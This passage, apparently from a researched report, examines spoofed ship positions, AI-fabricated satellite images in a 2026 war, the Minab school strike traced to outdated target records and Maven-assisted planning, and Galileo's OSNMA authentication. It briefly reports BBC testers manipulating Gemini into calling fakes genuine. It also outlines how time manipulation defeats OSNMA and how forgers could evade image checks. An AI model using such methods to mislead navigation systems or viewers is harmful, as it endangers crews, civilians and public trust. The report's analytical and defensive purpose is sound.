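$$t^* = -\frac{r\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}, \qquad d = \lVert r + v\,t^*\rVert.$$

If a ship is 4 nautical miles dead ahead and closing at 20 knots, the software predicts a collision in 12 minutes. If spoofing shifts that ship's broadcast position one mile to the side but leaves its reported course and speed unchanged, the software predicts that the ships will pass safely, one mile apart. If spoofing shifts both ships equally, their relative position does not change and the warning is still correct, although both crews may be wrong about where the nearest reef is. If spoofing places both ships at the same airport, the software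 calculates no distance between them and sounds a false collision alarm.

HFW points out that the rules already treat AIS as a supplement to radar and a human lookout. A shipowner whose crew relied on AIS during a spoofing attack therefore could not expect a court to reduce the owner's liability.

Receiving stations and satellites pass the same broadcasts to companies that track ships for banks, insurers and port operators. During the interference of 2025, Windward found false port calls in this data. HFW reports cases, without saying how many, in which reputable ships appeared to be on Iranian soil and were given a "red flag" in tracking databases. Their owners then had to pay to prove where the ships had been.

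Some crews falsify their own ships' positions. The tanker *Hyperion*, which several governments have sanctioned for carrying Russian oil, appeared to circle on land near Vladivostok while other ships on the same route had normal tracks. Switching off AIS would have been simpler, but insurers and ports are suspicious of ships that stop transmitting. Raymaker and colleagues estimate that 16 to 215 sanctioned vessels did something similar, a range too wide to show how common the practice is.

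Checking whether other ships' reported positions also jumped distinguishes a ship faking its own position from regional spoofing. The check fails for a smuggler inside a spoofed area, whose false track would look like everyone else's. An automatic sanctions filter can therefore flag an innocent ship there or miss a guilty one.

### Machine learning on contaminated tracks

The two large AIS studies rely mainly on fixed rules such as the 5 km limit, although Georgia Tech's method also uses a standard clustering algorithm to group the crossing lines. Raymaker and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues that used an isolation forest, a machine-learning method, to identify ships with falsified tracks. The method repeatedly splits the data at random and treats a track as unusual if it takes only a few splits to separate it from the rest.

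This suits a lone ship like the *Hyperion* better than a regional attack. When a hundred ships follow the same false circle, their tracks resemble one another and may need many splits to separate. A model trained on months of such data could even learn that ships near Kaliningrad often sail in circles. Removing every suspicious track before training would avoid that but leave the model with little data from the places where it most needs to work.

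There is little evidence of spoofed tracks misleading real models. The red flags that HFW describes are the closest examples, but HFW doesn't say whether a learned model, a fixed rule or a human analyst raised them. A useful test would be to add known false tracks to clean AIS data and count the wrong arrival times, collision warnings and sanctions alerts that result.

### Drones and missiles as the main target

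Most large-scale interference is probably not meant for civil traffic. Hunt describes it as a defence that all sides use against drones and missiles, whose signals also affect commercial ships. Researchers quoted in UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* suggest that Gulf states may be disrupting signals along their own shores to divert Iranian-designed drones, even though their own ships, aircraft and delivery drivers are affected too.

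The false positions support this explanation. A position at Queen Alia Airport would not fool a tanker's captain, and Raymaker and colleagues found that ships jumped there most often when the fighting in Gaza intensified. They still call the military explanation a hypothesis, because AIS data show where a receiver placed a ship, not who sent the signal. There are also exceptions, such as the pirates Hunt mentions, who use false signals to lure cargo ships into unsafe waters.

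### Risk to automated vehicles

The experience of the Abu Dhabi robotaxis suggests that interference meant to stop a drone is usually too crude to get past a car's outlier test. Continuing to navigate without satellites is harder. Lloyd's List Intelligence found that an interference event in the Gulf typically lasted three to four hours. With the acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared used earlier for a car, a position calculated from inertial sensors alone would be off by about 65 km after one hour. A car can match its surroundings to a map, and a ship near land can use radar and the coastline, but an automated ship in open water has far fewer landmarks.

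Regional interference also affects many vehicles at once. An operator whose remote staff can help one stranded vehicle at a time might suddenly have fifty that need help. An automated ship could also receive false AIS positions for the ships around it even when its own position was correct, so it would need radar or cameras to avoid them.

None of these counts measures the risk of a targeted attack like FusionRipper. The Georgia Tech threshold is about 2,000 times the sideways shift that puts a car in the opposite lane, so this method would not have found such attacks even if they were common.

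## Fabricated satellite images in recent conflicts

No dataset tracks the satellite images people share online the way AIS data tracks ships. Most evidence of fabricated images comes from fact-checkers, who investigate suspicious images one at a time. They had many to investigate during the 2026 war with Iran.

### The wrong base and the parked cars

On 28 February, the first day of the war, Iranian drones and missiles hit the headquarters of the US Navy's Fifth Fleet in Manama, Bahrain. BBC Verify confirmed several videos of the strikes, according to UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency. A fake satellite image of the same headquarters began to circulate the next day, after the Tehran Times, an English-language daily aligned with the Iranian state, posted "before" and "after" pictures on X and falsely said they showed the destruction of an American radar in Qatar.

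The "before" picture was real, but it showed Manama. DW's *Fact check* (2026) matched it to a Google Earth capture dated 10 February 2025. The "after" picture, which supposedly showed the destroyed base, was an AI-altered version of that capture. *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* (Chopra, 2026) reports that the clue was a row of cars in identical positions in both images.

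Suppose a row in a car park has 20 spaces and each is occupied half the time. If the spaces fill independently, the chance that two pictures taken a year apart show the same pattern is $0.5^{20}$, or about one in a million. The true chance is higher because some vehicles hardly ever move, so real spaces aren't independent. Even so, copying is a far better explanation for an exact match than coincidence. Comparing parked cars works only if the investigator can find the original picture, and a forger could defeat the check by rearranging the cars.

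This forger made other mistakes. The "after" picture has extra buildings at the top and bottom of the frame, as Summers (2026) points out in *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media*. Google's detection tool also found the invisible watermark that the company's image models leave.

DW counted more than 950,000 views of the newspaper's post, while Chopra reports millions of views as the picture spread across social media in several languages. The figures are compatible if Chopra's includes copies of the picture. Neither figure measures how many viewers believed it.

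Genuine satellite images from Planet Labs and Airbus later showed damage at the base. Summers notes that the damage included the white dome visible in the fake, although the details differed. Two missiles had also hit Al Udeid, the base in Qatar that many people thought the fake showed. A reader who concluded that both bases were undamaged because the picture was fake would have been wrong.

### Other wartime fakes

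A black-and-white satellite image of Qatar's Ras Laffan refinery in flames was fake, although Iran did fire missiles at the country's gas facilities. DW found that the smoke plumes were all at nearly the same stage, a sign that someone had pasted copies of one plume onto a real image of the tanks. The X account that posted the image used the name and logo of MizarVision, a Shanghai image-analysis company that says it has no X account.

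A month before the war, gunmen attacked the airport in Niamey, Niger, and the air base beside it. Crisis Group's *Islamic State Assault on Niger Airport Tests Military Rulers* says satellite imagery shows damage to at least three hangars at the base. Pictures online purported to show the main civilian terminal on fire. The satellite company Vantor told Chopra that its own images helped confirm that these were fakes, almost certainly AI-generated. Chopra does not say whether the fakes were overhead views or ordinary photographs.

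Myers of the NGA said in 2019 that the remedy for a fake image was a second image of the same place. Second images were harder to get during the war with Iran. DW reports that many satellite companies limited public access to detailed images so that nobody could use them to choose military targets. The restriction may have protected people on the ground, but it also gave forgers more time before anyone could contradict them.

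Another fake seemed to show three fighter jets painted on the ground at an Iranian airbase, with a bomb crater where the middle one had been. The caption said the United States had bombed a painting while Iran kept its real aircraft underground. One Facebook post on 6 March drew more than 224,000 reactions and 12,000 shares, according to Islam's *Image claiming U.S. struck painted fighter jets at an Iranian base was*. The painted decoy may never have existed, and Fact Crescendo's *Iran Did Not Confirm Painted Aircraft Decoys in Viral “Satellite” Images* found no evidence that Iran had confirmed the tactic.

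Google's tool found the company's watermark across the entire picture, which suggests that investigators had no original image to look up. The forger had also carelessly left gibberish coordinates printed on the image, which gave investigators a second clue.

### The MH17 images of 2014

Governments presented false satellite images long before they had generative AI. In July 2014 a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 (MH17) over eastern Ukraine. Russia's defence ministry then presented satellite images about the crash. The investigative group Bellingcat compared them with Google Earth's archive and found them fabricated, as IBTimes UK's *Google Earth AI Images Let Users Fake Events on Real Satellite Maps* recounts. Bellingcat also published a guide to checking image dates this way, Bellingcat's *Who to Trust, Google or the Russian MoD?*

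The method depends on dates. If a picture supposedly taken in July shows a field or a building site as it looked in May, and the archive shows that the site had changed by June, the claimed date is wrong. Pixel Envy's *How to Plant a Nuclear Plant in Iran* quotes a post in which Henk van Ess, a specialist in online research, stresses that every frame in Google's record has a date.

The same archive exposed both the MH17 images and the Tehran Times picture, so this check still works despite generative AI. Generative AI has made forgery cheaper and opened it to people without a government ministry's resources, but some forgers still work by hand. Brady Africk, who analyses public satellite images, told Chopra that some recent fakes were real images with signs of damage pasted on.

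Responsibility is also less clear for the Tehran Times picture than for the MH17 images. Russia's defence ministry presented the MH17 images itself, but the fact-checks of the newer picture do not establish who made it or whether the editors knew it was false.

### Google Earth's image generator

Google made such pictures even easier to produce on 30 July 2026, when it added its image model Nano Banana 2 to the web version of Google Earth. A user zoomed in on a place, clicked "create image" and typed a description, and the software redrew the current map view to match. Google's announcement, *Transform any place with Nano Banana in Google Earth* (Horowitz, 2026), suggested that teachers could show Pompeii before the eruption, planners could fill an empty lot in Tokyo with shops, and homeowners could see a cabin on their land before building it.

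Van Ess also asked the tool that day for images of refugees at the Mexican border, a nuclear plant in Iran, a crash in Amsterdam, and a hospital with a bomb crater in Gaza. He told NPR that the tool did not refuse any of these requests (*Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky*, 2026). NPR's journalists made images of Iran's Kharg Island on fire and of a flooded US Capitol. Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists made an image with a fake Russian missile silo next to a real one.

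Google at first defended the tool, saying that it blocked harmful topics and put an invisible watermark on every picture. Google withdrew the tool on 31 July, a day after the launch, saying that geospatial professionals had found it useful but that other people were sharing screenshots that appeared to break its policies. The company did not say which kinds of image it meant, according to Reuters' *Alphabet rolls back AI image generation in Google Earth over policy violations*.

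The screenshots matter because they get around Google's attempt to keep the pictures inside Google Earth. The tool's documentation, *Generate images with Nano Banana (Experimental)*, says that users could save a picture only to their own projects and could not download it directly. It also says that each picture had a visible watermark as well as the invisible one, although Hong (2026) reports in *Google quietly discontinues its Earth AI feature a day after its rollout* that there were only invisible marks. Cropping a screenshot can remove a visible mark near the edge.

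The tool does not appear to have returned as of early December 2026. Google said it would bring the tool back once it had stronger safeguards, according to PetaPixel's *Google Earth Pulls AI Image Generator After Users Created Misleading Images* (2026). A week after the withdrawal, Google did not immediately answer Hong's question about a return. In November, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews AI-Generated Images Coming Back* described an image generator reappearing for some users of Google Search, a separate product.

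### Did the tool make much difference?

Of the critics' two main arguments, the one about convenience is easier to assess. Jake Godin, a researcher at Bellingcat, told NPR that the tool made fakes easier to produce and so would lead to more of them. Van Ess said that one sentence could now do what used to take a screenshot, a second browser tab and some patience. By that description, the older method was already easy. The Tehran Times picture was made from a Google Earth image using Google's AI five months before the launch, and withdrawing the tool did not remove that method.

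*Google Earth AI Fiasco Underscores Why Tech Firms Must Listen to Outside* (anlen and Gregory, 2026), by two staff members of the human rights group WITNESS, says that journalists, investigators and even courts rely on Google Earth as a record, and that Google had briefly turned it into a tool for generating plausible alternatives to that record. *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* (Axios, 2026) quotes an account that follows military events, which called the harm to the credibility of satellite imagery "immediate" and "catastrophic".

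"Catastrophic" is probably too strong. The generated pictures did not appear on the ordinary map that other people see, and the archive of real captures did not change, so anyone could still use it to check a date. But the tool did give viewers reason to doubt screenshots from Google Earth. Korda adds that the watermark leaves viewers to do the checking, and few people who see a dramatic picture will upload it to a checking tool.

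The feature has legitimate uses, as Korda partly grants when he says that many people would use it harmlessly. Most of these uses would still work with a large label across the middle of the picture. A class could learn from a labelled view of Pompeii, and the same label would make a fake bomb crater of little use to a hoaxer. Blocking topics would hinder honest users more than labelling would. A city engineer may want to show residents what a flood would do to their streets, and that request is hard to distinguish from one for an image like NPR's flooded Capitol.

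### People deceived

Many people saw the fake satellite images in the wartime cases, and some surely believed them. But people also view, share and react to pictures that they doubt. No report on the Tehran Times picture or the painted aircraft traces a military, financial or political decision to either one. The false picture of the Carlisle Bridge in England, though not a satellite image, is better evidence of a practical effect because it stopped trains.

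Baig and Kietzmann (2026), in *Fact check*, describe AI-generated pictures from Iran that misled international news organizations, including their employer, DW. Several came from a picture agency, SalamPix. The example they show is of a protest, so this is only indirect evidence about how well newsrooms would catch a false satellite image.

### Genuine images dismissed as fake

Fakes can also harm people who never believe one. Suppose $R$ genuine and $F$ fabricated pictures of bomb damage are circulating, and a viewer can't tell them apart. The viewer's confidence that any one of them is genuine should then be

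$$\frac{R}{R+F}.$$

Among 90 genuine pictures and 10 fakes, a picture picked at random has a 90% chance of being genuine. With 90 of each, the chance falls to 50%, so the genuine pictures have lost much of their value as evidence although nobody has been careless. This helps people who want to deny real events, an advantage researchers call the "liar's dividend".

Alimardani and Rigot (2026), in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, describe a case from the first days of the war. After a strike on a school in Minab, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, newly dug graves. Some opposition accounts outside Iran called it AI-generated, but later checks confirmed that it was authentic. EBU's *AI on the frontlines* reports that Grok, the chatbot built into X, for hours kept wrongly describing a genuine picture of the damaged school as old, and users cited its answer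 as proof.

A fake image can discredit the real event it depicts. In April a pro-Israel commentator posted an AI-generated picture of bloodstained streets in Tehran and claimed it showed the killing of protesters there in January. The killings were real, but Alimardani and Rigot argue that the exposed fake helped the Iranian government cast doubt on all the evidence of them. The Tehran Times picture could have cast similar doubt on evidence of the damage in Bahrain.

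These cases all concern pictures taken, or supposedly taken, on the ground. For satellite images, the harm is so far a prediction. Godin expects governments to dismiss real satellite images as fake more often, and van Ess told readers that officials can do this without using Google's tool, because everybody knows it exists. A satellite image has some protection that a phone photograph lacks, since a second company may have photographed the same place that week.

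### Automated systems misled

No operational AI system is publicly known to have acted on a fabricated satellite image. The closest evidence comes from chatbots that people use to check pictures, where an error can mislead the user but is far removed from a military targeting error. In BBC tests reported by PetaPixel, Google's Gemini usually recognized fakes made in Google Earth, but the testers found a way to make it call them real. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, recorded 39 major chatbot errors in five months, including a claim that an AI-generated picture of an aircraft window was genuine.

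Korda doubts that fabricated images alone would influence targeting. That is plausible for an army that relies on its own satellites, but systems that also collect public posts, such as software that alerts aid agencies or commodity traders to fires and explosions, may be more vulnerable.

### Fakes that nobody reports

Fact-checkers can report only the fakes they expose. Jewish News' *AI fakes and recycled war footage flood social media amid Iran conflict* reports that Full Fact found at least 20 widely shared examples of misleading war images and videos, which it regarded as a fraction of the total. Twenty exposed cases would imply about 25 fakes in total if fact-checkers catch 80% of them, or about 400 if they catch 5%, and nobody knows the actual share.

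The exposed fakes are probably also cruder than those that went undetected. Several contained gibberish coordinates, copied smoke or cars in the same positions as a year earlier. Others were identified by Google's watermark, so forgers who used Google's models are easier to catch than those who used a model without a watermark. Fact-checkers also tend to choose images that have already spread widely, so they would miss a careful fake sent to a single analyst.

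Armies may also keep cases of fabricated images secret. An army that bombed an empty field because of a fake image would be unlikely to announce it, and one that detected the fake might keep quiet to avoid revealing how. The lack of public cases is therefore only weak evidence that no military system has been misled.

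## The Minab school strike: outdated records in AI-assisted targeting

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The strike was misdirected by outdated US military records, which still listed the building as part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Nobody has shown that a forged image misdirected a strike in the war.

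The fullest public account is a Bloomberg investigation, which the Los Angeles Times ran in September as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Its main sources, unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry, blamed old intelligence, a rushed timetable, cuts to the staff who protect civilians, and too much reliance on Maven Smart System. Public satellite images support the explanation that the intelligence was old, while the claim about overreliance on Maven is the most disputed.

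### What Maven Smart System does

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017, when its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. Google worked on the project until 2018, when its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over soon afterwards. The project produced Maven Smart System, which puts drone video, radar and other intelligence on one map. According to CSIS, it also includes language models that help analysts query documents and look for patterns across thousands of detections.

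People make the final decision to strike. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to officials, Maven identified the most important targets in the Iran campaign and helped choose the weapons.

Accounts of the language model's role differ. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, Anthropic's model, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Military Times adds that it ranked targets and drafted legal justifications for striking them. But The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not create targets directly but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Defense One (2026) similarly describes it as one part of the larger system. In the case of the school, the model's exact role probably matters less than which documents it could read, because a model that ranks sites by their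 database entries will pass on any error in those entries.

Most published figures on Maven measure its speed and size, not mistakes. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps using the platform needed about 20 people to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell, which had more than 2,000. Maven had over 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS estimates that the 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war were ten times as many as was possible before Maven.

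According to Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 and cited by Military Times, Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. The models have probably improved since then. These figures have little bearing on Minab, because the school's military label came from a file, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that a model misidentified the school as a barracks.

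In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) explains how such a file leads to a strike. The base at Minab was probably a "deliberate" target, one that planners choose in advance. US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, keeps a list of such sites that analysts have built up over decades. AI mostly helps find targets that move or that nobody has identified yet.

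### How the school became a target

The building's military label was once correct. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) applied it because the building originally belonged to the neighbouring IRGC naval base, according to Just Security. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, cited by Military Times, dates the wall separating the two to between 2013 and 2016. Bloomberg found that the walls and separate entrances were complete by 2017. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

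Reuters found that the school had a website and active social media accounts and appeared in Iranian business listings.

At least one American analyst noticed the changes. In 2019 the analyst recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, which planners use to develop targets. According to The Decoder, other staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database.

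NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* relays a finding by The New York Times in June that the images planners used were seven years old and did not show the school. But commercial images from early 2019, seven years before the strike, already showed the walls and the football pitch. Perhaps the planners' images were slightly older, or too coarse to show the markings on the pitch. The images may also have shown the changes, and a viewer who expected a naval base may not have recognized them. In that case, newer images might not have helped unless someone had compared them with older ones.

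Planners had little time to recheck the targets. After negotiations with Iran collapsed, they had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days, according to The New Indian Express. They had reportedly also added hundreds of new locations to the lists in the weeks before the war, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* Staff had once needed hours to prepare a list of proposed targets and check that it suited an operation's aims. Bloomberg's sources said Maven cut much of this work to several minutes. The Minab site was entered in the system under its old classification and was among the targets recommended for the first day.

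Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school that Saturday morning, although a spokesman for Iran's education ministry counted three strikes. The school had announced it was closing because of the war, but parents said they had half an hour or less to collect their children.

Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company and has no inside knowledge of the case, told Military Times that the missiles almost certainly struck the coordinates the planners had supplied. The location therefore seems to have been accurate, but the description attached to it was years out of date. This error did not require an enemy to forge or alter the record. A digital signature from the DIA would have confirmed that the record was authentic without revealing that the building was a school.

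### Counting the dead

Early death tolls were higher than later ones. Iranian authorities first reported 168 deaths, according to *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). On 3 March the Iranian judiciary's news agency counted at least 110 schoolchildren among the dead, but its breakdown of 66 boys and 54 girls adds up to 120. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 deaths on 11 March.

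On 9 April the county prosecutor in Minab reduced the official total to 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a school bus driver, a pharmacy technician from the clinic next door and a six-month-old fetus. The explosions had made many bodies so hard to identify that the authorities needed DNA tests, which may explain some of the earlier overcounting. In October WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) carried the findings of the news outlet Drop Site, whose reporters had interviewed teachers, parents and rescuers. Drop Site counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers. Because these figures match the prosecutor's, the two counts may not be independent.

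Airwars (2026), an organization that tracks civilian deaths in war, lists at least 157 dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or under. Because it does not accept a government's list as sufficient, it looked for other sources that mentioned each person on the prosecutor's list, and found them for 152 people. Bloomberg's figures are consistent with this, at more than 150 dead and at least 123 children. The Airwars count is the easiest for an outsider to check because it gives the names.

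### The checks that missed the error

The outdated label could have come to light at several points before the strike.

| Opportunity | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|
| An analyst's observations, 2019 | Stored in a system with no link to the main database | Los Angeles Times |
| Optional vetting of the intelligence behind a target | Unclear whether Centcom began it | The Decoder |
| Human recheck, usually 24 to 48 hours before a strike | The site stayed on the list | Albergotti |
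| Software comparison of old and new images | Available on request, but unclear whether anyone asked | Albergotti |
| Review by specialists in preventing civilian harm | Did not take place | Los Angeles Times |

The image comparison depended on the human recheck. Albergotti explains that reviewers commonly request a comparison after they notice something odd about a target. A reviewer with an old picture and an old label has nothing odd to notice, so the most outdated records are the least likely to prompt a comparison.

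Adding reviewers doesn't help much if they all work from the same file. Analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders normally all examine a target, and confidence in the military label reportedly stayed high at each stage. A lawyer who reads that a building is an IRGC facility can judge whether the law permits an attack on an IRGC facility, but not whether the building is one. The reviewers' agreement added little evidence that the label was correct, just as two street maps copied from the same base map do little to confirm each other.

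Specialists in civilian harm might have brought in different information, because their work includes mapping the civilians and civilian buildings around a target. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people. Bloomberg's sources said that Centcom's team went from ten people to one. According to TribLive, a Centcom spokesman denied that only one person was doing this work but gave no other number. Bloomberg's sources also said that Centcom had decided not to involve the team in planning, so even a full team might not have seen the site. If they had seen it, Bloomberg found it unclear whether their checks would have raised doubts.

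The military also keeps a no-strike list of places that its forces must not attack. A former Pentagon official told TribLive that people there knew the list was out of date, and that work to update it stopped after the cuts. Turse (2026) adds in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining staff's work.

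Some officials may have known that the intelligence was old. In July, three sources told CNN that senior officers had ignored warnings about it, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If the sources are right, better software alone would not have solved the problem, because officers could have ignored its warnings too.

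### Was AI to blame?

Less than two weeks after the strike, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they thought was a familiar human one. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, agreed, saying that the people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs had failed to notice the school or add it to the database. Albergotti himself argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because a simple internet search could have found the school.

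That is plausible only if somebody has set up the software to make such a search. No published account describes Maven giving a warning about Minab.

Officials told Bloomberg of later evidence from the Pentagon's inquiry that some Centcom staff had assumed Maven would flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it was unclear why they thought so. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence of a fault in its software. Two people familiar with the company's contracts said that the government had primary responsibility for data quality, but that users often understand such tools differently from what the contracts specify.

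These accounts are compatible. People let the record go out of date, the software processed it as designed, and some users thought the software was doing a check that nobody had assigned to it. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for excessive trust in a machine's output, but here the trust extended to a function the machine may not have had. No public evidence shows that a reviewer skipped a check at Minab because of this belief, so over-reliance is a credible contributing cause, but a less certain one than the uncorrected record.

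Speed may also have contributed, even if the software added no errors of its own. Suppose planners select $N$ targets from records that are $t$ years old, a small share $\lambda$ of military sites becomes civilian each year, and reviewers catch a share $c$ of the outdated labels. The expected number of civilian sites that remain on the list is about

$$N\,\lambda\,t\,(1-c).$$

The rates in this example are invented, since no one has published the real ones. If one site in 1,000 changes each year and the records are seven years old, a list of 100 targets contains 0.7 outdated labels on average. Reviewers who catch 90% of them leave 0.07. A list of 1,000 targets contains seven outdated labels, and if the same reviewers are so rushed that they catch only half, 3.5 remain, 50 times as many as before. Even if the reviewers were still as accurate, ten times as many targets would mean ten times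 as many mistakes, because a system that only speeds up target selection doesn't improve the records or the checks.

Palantir has since added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and looks for inconsistencies or reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. That suggests such a check was technically possible, but outsiders can't tell how well it works without knowing how many errors it missed and how many false alarms it raised. If it works badly, it could encourage the same misplaced confidence, since the product's description would give users some reason to trust it.

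Legal responsibility for the strike remains with commanders, not software. In September a UN fact-finding mission said that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, specifically an indiscriminate attack. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, though Bloomberg's sources say some Pentagon staff knew within hours that it was responsible.

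The Pentagon's report could settle several of these questions. The inquiry began in March, and for months officials described it as nearly complete. In October, Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report back until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress contained provisions to force its release. The Pentagon does not appear to have published it by early December 2026.

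### The databases behind the target list

The main target database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. The DIA is replacing it with a more automated system called MARS, but the replacement is years behind schedule. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB, so the 2019 note from Minab was probably not the only one that planners couldn't see.

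Old data was already a problem in the mid-2010s, when some target data in Syria was 10 or 20 years old. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, identified long-standing deficiencies in 2020, according to The Decoder. The Decoder doesn't list them, so its account suggests that the Pentagon had years of warning about the system in general but doesn't establish that auditors had warned about unlinked notes. In an April 2025 report on the Pentagon's wider plan to connect its sensors and commanders, the GAO criticized restrictive data rules and the lack of a framework to guide the work. CSIS cites that report as a reason to doubt how soon Maven can deliver the plan.

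Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, blames people more than databases and believes a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a dying career field and said he could hardly find people to fill posts as early as 2017. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip the optional vetting before the first day of a new campaign.

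Connecting the databases would have put the analyst's note where planners could find it, but a person or program would still have had to act on it. A simpler change would be to show, beside every target, the date someone last confirmed its position and the date someone last confirmed its use. Buildings rarely move, so an old date for position is usually harmless. An old date for use would have been a reason to recheck Minab, unless someone had renewed the date by copying the previous entry. Software can instantly sort 1,000 targets by that date, so a small staff could focus on the oldest records. Some targeting experts also favour automatic comparisons with public maps.

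### Maven and civilian harm in Somalia and Syria

Minab is a single case and cannot show whether Maven makes strikes more or less dangerous to civilians overall. Shabibi (2026) examines this question in *Maven's dawn*, a study for Airwars in partnership with The Intercept. It focuses on Somalia, where the United States had already been carrying out covert raids and drone strikes for over a decade. The study relates the record of civilian harm to the arrival of Maven's image-reading models at Baledogle airbase in December 2017, a date taken from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Shabibi reports that civilian harm increased with the introduction of AI and finds no evidence that AI reduced it.

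The second finding is easier to defend than the first. A comparison over time can't separate Maven's effect from the effects of other changes. In March 2017 the Trump administration greatly loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia, so civilian harm could have risen without any new software. Total harm can also rise while each strike becomes safer, if the number of strikes grows fast enough. The military also has not disclosed which strikes used the models, so a strike after December 2017 may not have involved Maven.

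Shabibi also describes a strike in which Maven did play a direct part, according to Manson's book. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, the software detected a vehicle that American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and tore off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim.

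If Barakat's account is right, the error at Barisha was almost the reverse of the one at Minab. Fresh data would have exposed the mistake at the school. At Barisha, the image was live and the software correctly found a vehicle, but the image did not show who was inside, so the commander needed other evidence that the men were a threat.

According to Airwars, the Pentagon first publicly linked particular strikes to Maven in February 2024, after it had attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. A fuller list of strikes that used Maven, with the age of the records behind each target, would allow a better test than the one in Somalia. Researchers could compare those strikes with ones made without Maven in the same months and under the same rules, and check whether the oldest records led to the most civilian deaths.

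## Trials of safeguards

Each safeguard stops only some kinds of bad data, just as a digital signature would not have caught the outdated record at Minab.

The most realistic trials concern satellite navigation. At Jammertest, held every September on the Norwegian island of Andøya, engineers face jamming and spoofing signals in the open air. The 2025 event drew 360 participants from 120 organisations, according to ESA's *Navigating through interference at Jammertest*. Safeguards for images and site records seem to have no comparable trials.

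### Galileo's delayed keys

Galileo's authentication service, OSNMA, protects the navigation message, which contains the satellites' orbits and the time. Each satellite has only 600 bits available for this every 30 seconds, and an ordinary digital signature takes about 512. Galileo therefore sends short codes, called tags, and releases the secret key for each tag later.

The satellite usually sends its navigation data in one half-minute block, the tag in the next and the key in the one after that. The receiver calculates a tag from the data and the key, and compares it with the tag that arrived earlier. A forger can receive the key too, but by then receivers no longer accept new tags made with it. A random guess at the tag has about one chance in a trillion of being right, because the European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document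 (SDD)* (2025) requires receivers to check at least 40 bits.

The receiver also has to know that the key came from Galileo. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation*, explain that the keys form a chain,

$$K_i = H(K_{i+1}),$$

where $H$ is a function that is easy to calculate and practically impossible to reverse. Galileo starts with a secret last key, works back to $K_0$ and signs $K_0$. It then releases $K_1$, $K_2$ and so on. A receiver that hears $K_5$ applies $H$ five times and checks that the result is $K_0$. Nobody can calculate $K_6$ from $K_5$, so hearing one key doesn't help a forger with the next.

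This authentication works only if the receiver's clock is roughly correct. Receivers typically tolerate a difference of up to 30 seconds between their own clock and the time in the signal. In Wang and colleagues' tests, receivers with the wrong time accepted false positions as authenticated.

In field tests at earlier Jammertests, receivers using the service could tell genuine messages from altered ones, according to ESA's *Galileo vs. spoofing* (2026). *OSNMA*, by Pirsiavash, Broumandan and Kennedy, describes the 2023 event in more detail. Their prototype, from the receiver maker NovAtel, raised an alert whenever the false signals contained invented orbits or altered authentication data. When a transmitter rebroadcast genuine signals, the prototype classified them as authentic and reported a false position. This was expected, since the authentication tags don't cover the signals' travel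 time.

A safeguard is also of little use if it can't confirm genuine signals. Pirsiavash and colleagues measured this ability in Calgary, Canada. In *Experimental Assessment of OSNMA-Enabled GNSS Positioning in Interference-Affected RF Environments*, Rusu-Casandra and Lohan (2025) measured it on Romanian roads near the Ukrainian border.

| Test | Conditions | Authenticated |
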